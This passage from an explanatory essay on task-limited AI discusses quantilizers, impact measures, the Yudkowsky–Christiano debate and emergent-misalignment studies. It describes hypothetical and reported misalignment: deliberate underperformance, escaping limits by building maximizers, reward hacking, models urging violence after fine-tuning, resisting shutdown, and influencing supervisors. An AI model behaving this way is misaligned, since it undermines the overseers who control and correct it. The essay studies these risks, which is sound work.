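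An AI that only has to meet its target on average can still cause extreme outcomes. The researchers who developed the approach give the example of an AI with the goal of returning the Earth's temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with the probabilities set so that the expected temperature was exactly right. The researchers' remedy relies on there usually being many policies that meet the same target, whereas few achieve a maximum. The AI can therefore choose among the policies that meet the target by general safety criteria, such as how much each one changes the AI's surroundings.

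This freedom is an advantage, but the criteria are proxies too. If the AI looks for the policy that does best on one of them, edge instantiation can return. For example, an AI that minimized the variation in its results would have the same reason to take control as the widget-making AI. The AI therefore has to accept a moderately good score on its safety criteria as well.

Exact targets can also make an AI underperform on purpose. If painting a car normally works 99% of the time, an AI with a target of exactly 95% must occasionally not try. Designers can avoid this by accepting any result within a range. A more serious limitation is that the approach requires a fixed decision procedure, separate from what the AI has learned about the world. A language model learns about the world and how to make decisions together in a single network, so developers can't simply add this procedure to it.

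### Performance and staying mild

All these restraints give up some of what makes a powerful AI attractive. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting an AI's capability also limits the value it can produce, and they regard reducing the risk without this loss as an open problem. In the long run, according to Arbital, a quantilizer would also tend to fall short of a very good future if that future is very unlikely as things stand, because it avoids making unlikely outcomes too probable.

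The performance lost by limiting the search matters less for a job like painting a car, where the best possible plan is hardly better than an ordinary one. It matters most for tasks that people can't do themselves. A company competing on such tasks would be tempted to increase the optimization pressure a little at a time, and in the λ example each increase would improve its product until shortly before the disasters began.

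Even if people accept the drawbacks of a mild AI, it might not stay mild. An AI that accepts any plan with an expected score above 0.95 can accept keeping its current way of thinking, but it can also accept becoming a maximizer. Arbital therefore describes satisficing as consistent under reflection but not stable. The AI could also escape its limits without rewriting itself, by building another AI or by choosing the best option at a step where it would have chosen randomly, which is often just as easy to program.

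A quantilizer has some protection against building a maximizer, because it is at most 1/q times as likely to do so as its trusted source. But this protection depends on the source rarely building one. People often hand difficult work to machines to save effort, and Arbital notes that a sufficiently clever and lazy person might eventually build an AI to do a job. An imitation of people who often delegate to powerful optimizers would do so too.

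Limiting the AI's effort doesn't solve the problem, because starting a very powerful optimizer may take little effort. Arbital suggests that an AI could be allowed to build other AIs that are at least as mild as itself. To apply this rule, designers would need to measure how hard each new system optimizes. They couldn't just forbid the AI to create anything that pushes the world towards a target, since even a thermostat does that.

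## How much of human values does a task-limited AI need?

An AI that changes nothing outside its task needs a goal that is right only about the task. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this in their Proposition 2. Let a stand for the attributes of the world that the AI's goal names and b for those it omits, with b₀ as their values at the start. The person sets the proxy to

Ũ(a) = U(a, b₀),

where U is true utility. If the AI keeps b at b₀, then U and Ũ are equal in every state it can bring about. Any gain on the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility, however hard the AI searches.

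If the budget for the same four goods puts 70 units in one and 10 in each of the others, the true value is 11.16. An AI has a goal that names only the good with 70 units and one of the others, and it may not touch the remaining two. It splits its 80 units equally between the two named goods, which raises the true value to 11.98. Its goal contains nothing about how much people value the other two goods.

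Small changes to the omitted things needn't ruin this. If the AI took one unit from each of the other two goods and used them for the named ones, the true value would still improve, to 11.82. Some tolerance is essential, because no real job leaves everything else as it was. Even filling a cauldron uses water, electricity and time. But the change has to be small in its effect on what people value, and physical size is a poor guide to that, since a blood clot weighing less than a gram can kill someone.

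The builders therefore have to specify what the AI should hold fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to keep a robot from affecting a large set of attributes that nobody has fully identified. If the builders had to list everything people care about, they would need much of the same knowledge as the builders of a world-optimizer, and would avoid only the work of weighing the items against each other.

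### Defining a small effect

A low impact measure is an attempt to tell an AI to leave the rest of the world alone without listing everything it shouldn't disturb. According to Arbital's *Low impact*, which changes are bad depends on everything people value, but "have fewer side effects" might be a much simpler idea that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training. The hope is that it would also cover things the builders forgot to mention.

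One version compares the results of a plan π with the results of doing nothing, π₀. The AI subtracts from its score a penalty proportional to

E[distance between the outcome of π and the outcome of π₀].

The distance is hard to define. If it counts how many things a plan affects, every plan gets the same penalty, because even twitching a thumb has a tiny gravitational effect on atoms across the galaxy. The penalty then has no influence on which plan the AI chooses. An AI with a crude model of physics might not know about these effects, so it would behave well in tests and lose its restraint when its model improved.

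Suppose the distance instead measures how far things move. The weather is chaotic, so almost any action eventually changes where most of the atmosphere's air ends up. Deliberately sending a hurricane towards a city would then add little to the AI's penalty.

Other failures occur when an AI tries hard to minimize the penalty. Arbital gives the example of an AI that has to cure cancer with the least possible change to the world. It might kill enough people to keep the death rate where it was, take control of the weather so that its later actions no longer disturb it, or spread across galaxies to keep everything as it would have been. In these cases edge instantiation affects the penalty itself, and the AI exerts enormous power to follow an instruction to do little.

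Two AIs could even have a large effect together while each counts its own effect as almost zero. If each would finish the job if the other stopped, each can calculate that the world would be much the same without its contribution. Arbital credits this problem to the researcher Stuart Armstrong.

A mild search removes much of the danger from exotic plans, because an AI that accepts the first ordinary plan with a low enough penalty has no reason to look into weather control. But the penalty must still be sensible for ordinary plans, and it has trouble with the good effects of the task. A cure for cancer should make people healthier and the population larger. The penalty counts these as side effects, so it discourages the results people wanted.

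Exempting everything that follows from completing the task would allow too much. If an AI paints a car pink using tiny self-copying machines, the machines' later spread also follows from the paint job. People would mind the machines spreading but wouldn't mind noticing that the car is pink. However, a measure that relied on this difference would have to include information about what people value.

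Arbital discusses exempting only a task's typical consequences. Most ways of painting a car lead people to notice the colour, while very few lead to machines that consume the neighbourhood. But if the task is to shut down a nuclear power plant, people want the AI to take special care to prevent a leak, rather than accept the amount of radiation such a shutdown typically releases.

### Shah's objection

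Rohin Shah doubts that any impact measure can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let an AI do useful things. Two of these properties are easy to combine. For example, a penalty that rules out every action except doing nothing is independent of human values and safe, but it makes the AI useless.

Shah illustrates the conflict with AlphaGo, a program that beat top human players at the board game Go. In a world where people cared enormously about humans being the best at games, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. A measure that doesn't depend on values would give AlphaGo the same score in both worlds, so a rule based on it would either permit the catastrophe in that world or forbid a harmless program in ours.

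Alex Turner replied that our goals are not of this form. A program can win at Go and leave people able to switch it off, whereas real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals. Turner had proposed a measure based on this idea that penalizes an AI for changing how well it could achieve a wide range of goals.

Shah's example is logically sound, because a measure that ignores values can't distinguish between two worlds that differ only in values. Turner's reply shows that the missing information might be modest. The reply relies on the general fact that people can recover from most losses if they keep their options open, which is far less than a full account of what they care about. There are exceptions, since nobody recovers from being killed and a person in agony suffers even if the agony ends.

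Victoria Krakovna, a researcher who has compared several impact measures, came to agree with Shah. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the host asked her how a measure could use anything other than what people care about to distinguish a hurricane that an AI causes by accident from one it deliberately sends to a city. Krakovna answered that a measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. The practical question is therefore how much an AI needs to know about those values.

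### The burrito and the pseudo-genie

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this in the comments on Arbital's page about task-limited AI. Yudkowsky described an AI that carries out short-term orders cautiously and describes its plans and their likely consequences for people to check before it acts. He thought it more likely than not that a sovereign would be much harder to build safely than this one. But he allowed that nearly all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything its builders specify, in which case a sovereign would be only slightly harder.

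His example is a cautious AI asked to make a burrito. It can do this without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. It avoids unnecessary effects and reports any large ones it expects, so it doesn't have to work out exactly what counts as harm. It would sometimes avoid things nobody minds and ask unnecessary questions, but these mistakes are minor.

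Christiano doubted that this was easier. He didn't think an AI could carry out instructions well unless it could predict what its user would call harmful. He also thought errors in these predictions would mostly do little damage, because an AI that misjudged its user would do something slightly unwanted for a while rather than competently pursue an alien goal. For example, he expected that even without a subtle understanding of human values, an AI predicting his instructions would hardly ever predict one that foreseeably led to his death.

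He supported this with an argument about a "pseudo-genie":

1. Start with a task-limited AI, or genie, that is safe when people supervise it.
2. Build a second AI that works in the same way, except that it consults a person only occasionally. The rest of the time, it predicts what the person would say and acts as if they had said it.
3. If its predictions are accurate, the second AI fails catastrophically only where the first one would. This is Christiano's weak claim.
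4. If the person behaves sensibly, the second AI fails catastrophically only where the first would or where it makes a prediction that is obviously and badly wrong. This is his strong claim.
5. Anyone who can build a safe genie therefore has a fairly clear way to remove most of the human supervision.

Christiano cared about the last step because constant supervision would soon become impractical. People would have to take part in every important decision, and they might need help from other AIs that would also need supervision.

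Yudkowsky mostly accepted the weak claim, but noted that a person who has actually answered the last 99 questions might answer the next one differently from someone who hasn't seen them. He also expected that most genies worth building would be unable to predict people reliably at the most critical moments, so the conversion would fail then.

He had more serious doubts about the strong claim. Imagine ten barrels that a person can look into and an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls and the tenth contains white ones. The person says "red" about each of the first nine, so the AI predicts "red" for the tenth. The mistake is obvious to the person, but the prediction was reasonable given what the AI knew. A new moral question might be like the tenth barrel.

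Small errors can also add up. Suppose a person has a 5% chance of raising an important objection in any one round of instructions. Over 100 rounds, they have a 99.4% chance of raising it at least once. An AI that always predicts the most likely response is right 95% of the time but never predicts the objection. The AI could avoid this by drawing its predictions at random with the correct probabilities, but it would need to know how likely a rare objection is.

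Language models have since become good at predicting what people would object to, which supports Christiano's view that a useful AI will have this knowledge. Whether its errors are harmless depends on how hard it searches for plans. Christiano warned that something might go wrong if an AI optimized its plans to avoid being classified as objectionable. If the search stays mild, his view is plausible for single errors, but Yudkowsky's example of the missing objection remains a problem.

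Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano thinks the AI's own goal has to include everything people value. Yudkowsky's burrito-maker relies on caution and asking questions, while Christiano's AI relies on predicting what its user would say. They disagree about how much the AI has to know about human values to serve people.

### What remains without the extremes

A mild AI can still misunderstand its instructions. Someone who asks it to "clean up" a folder might want the files sorted or most of them deleted, and neither reading is extreme. The conservative categories that Arbital recommends would keep the AI close to familiar examples, but they don't help when the user's words fit two ordinary tasks equally well.

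Ordinary side effects also remain. A careless employee might have deleted another team's file to free up storage space, just as the agent did. Such harms are usually limited, so people can often notice and repair them. An AI could make this easier by choosing plans that people can stop halfway with little lasting effect.

Both problems would matter less if the AI knew when to ask. A simple rule is to ask whenever

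p · L > c,

where p is the chance that the AI has misunderstood, L is the harm if it has, and c is the cost of interrupting someone. If a wrongly deleted file does 1,000 times as much harm as an interruption, the AI should ask whenever it is less than 99.9% sure. But it can apply the rule only if it recognises that the instruction is ambiguous and has a rough idea of L. It therefore needs some sense of what matters to people, though the estimate can be crude if the AI errs towards asking.

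An impact measure might help here even if it couldn't safely guide the AI by itself. Arbital suggests using one to sort a plan's effects by size and show the largest to the AI's supervisors, who would decide which are good. The AI would still overlook harms that the measure rates as small, such as the loss of a single file. It might also learn to influence its supervisors if their approval made its work easier.

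### Can training produce narrow values?

These designs assume that builders can decide which values an AI has. But developers train models on examples and rewards, and the effects can spread far beyond the task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on computer code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

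The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant that wrote them. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that they presented as educational. An assistant that writes flawed code for a lesson is being helpful, unlike one that slips it to an unsuspecting user.

Domingues and colleagues tested how general the effect is by training eight models on each of 13 harmful datasets. They then tested the models for eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination, leaving out questions from the same subject area as the training data. They measured each shift as the change in a model's misbehaviour rate divided by the largest possible increase. For example, a model that goes from misbehaving in 20% of its answers to 60% has a shift of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5.

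| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The two newest models changed least, but Qwen3.8-27B may have changed little because the training method altered a smaller part of it than of the others. Ministral lost some general ability, which may account for part of its high figure. Each model had only one training run per dataset, so another run might give somewhat different numbers.

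Control models trained on the same questions with good answers showed almost no shift. For task-limited AI, this means that narrow training doesn't by itself make a model worse outside its task, but narrow training on bad examples can.

Developers can produce bad examples without meaning to. Domingues and colleagues cite studies in which models became broadly misaligned after learning reward hacking, both on harmless tasks and in the kind of reinforcement learning that companies use for their products. Researchers at Anthropic reported the second result in November 2025. A coding AI that learns to cheat on its tests may therefore become misaligned in other areas too.

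A model can be trained to misbehave in only one area, but this takes extra work. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes models that give bad medical advice but answer other questions normally. The researchers trained them by penalizing any change in behaviour in other areas. In a later conference paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, they report that the general solution is more stable and more efficient than the narrow one, which may be why ordinary training tends to find it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

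Developers can also change what the training examples imply by explicitly asking for the unwanted behaviour during training, so that a model that produces it is following instructions. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog cites evidence that this technique, called inoculation prompting, can prevent emergent misalignment, but warns that longer training sometimes weakens the benefit.

Some researchers think the effect is less robust than it looks. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely due to differences in answer length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign models. This is evidence against a deep and permanent change in a model's values. But builders still lack fine control, because something as superficial as length affected the result so much.

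### Broad values for bounded work

Anthropic gives its models broad values even though most of their work consists of bounded tasks. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, says that the company wants Claude to have the values, knowledge and wisdom to be safe and beneficial "across all circumstances". An earlier version listed separate principles. When it announced the new one, Anthropic said that models need to understand the reasons for good behaviour to use judgement in new situations, but acknowledged that specific rules can make a model's actions more predictable.

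This doesn't refute the claim that a task-limited AI can do without most human values. Claude helps with many kinds of tasks, and each may involve something different that people care about. An AI that only made burritos could manage with far fewer values. But the experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that models draw general lessons from narrow examples, which gives developers a reason to train for good character even when the work is narrow.

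The researcher Max Harms proposes nearly the opposite. He would give an AI only one goal, corrigibility, which is roughly a willingness to accept human control and correction. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview recorded in October 2025, Harms argues that a goal such as making the world good gives an AI reasons to resist being shut down that it would otherwise lack. Wiblin also writes that essentially nobody had tested the idea in experiments. The results on emergent misalignment raise doubt about whether training could produce such a narrow goal, although they come from training on harmful examples rather than obedient ones.

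### Values as a filter

Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that an AI can have somewhat strange values and still be safe if it uses them to reject bad actions. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would create a nearly worthless world if it optimized hard enough. But he argues that people don't need to build an AI that optimizes this hard for long-term goals, because one that safely follows instructions would be enough for most purposes.

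Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some unusual cases. If the first AI is safe because it refuses to lie its way to power, the second may well be safe too, because schmonesty only has to rule out such lies in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets.

He compares this to recognising cats in new photographs, which image classifiers do quite reliably despite adversarial examples. Finding the most cat-like image possible would be a much harder test. Similarly, a person who values honesty usually rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest for other reasons, without looking for the most honest action possible.

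But a filter's tolerance for error depends on how the AI chooses among the plans that pass. If the filter misses one harmful plan among thousands, an AI that picks at random will rarely take it, but an AI that picks the most profitable plan may take it every time. Carlsmith's argument is therefore strongest when the AI's search is mild.

Carlsmith recognises this danger as the nearest unblocked strategy and points out that more human-like values wouldn't remove it. An AI with a perfectly human concept of honesty could still find a way to take power without lying. Even an AI that shared people's long-term goals exactly would have a reason to take control in order to achieve them.

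The weight an AI gives a rule also matters. If it gives honesty too little weight, it will lie when the gain is large enough. If it gives honesty infinite weight, it may become obsessed with reducing the tiny chance that something it says counts as a lie. Carlsmith thinks builders should give such rules a large but finite weight.

Carlsmith asks critics for an argument that corrigibility is as fragile as they believe human values to be. They would have to show that an AI with slightly different motives, but the same behaviour in training, would probably seek power in the situations it later meets. He hasn't seen such an argument, and he thinks it would have to account for how well current models generalize. The challenge is fair, but the lack of an argument for fragility doesn't establish that corrigibility is robust. Carlsmith himself considers relying on superhuman AIs with poorly understood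 motives extremely dangerous.

He also accepts that people will want some AIs to pursue distant results, such as making them a lot of money over ten years. That task has an end date, but running a business for that long affects employees, customers and the place where it operates. The AI would have to recognise harm to much of what people care about, even if it never had to rank whole worlds by those values. By contrast, an AI asked to make a burrito could manage with a recipe, a few conservative rules about the kitchen and someone to ask.
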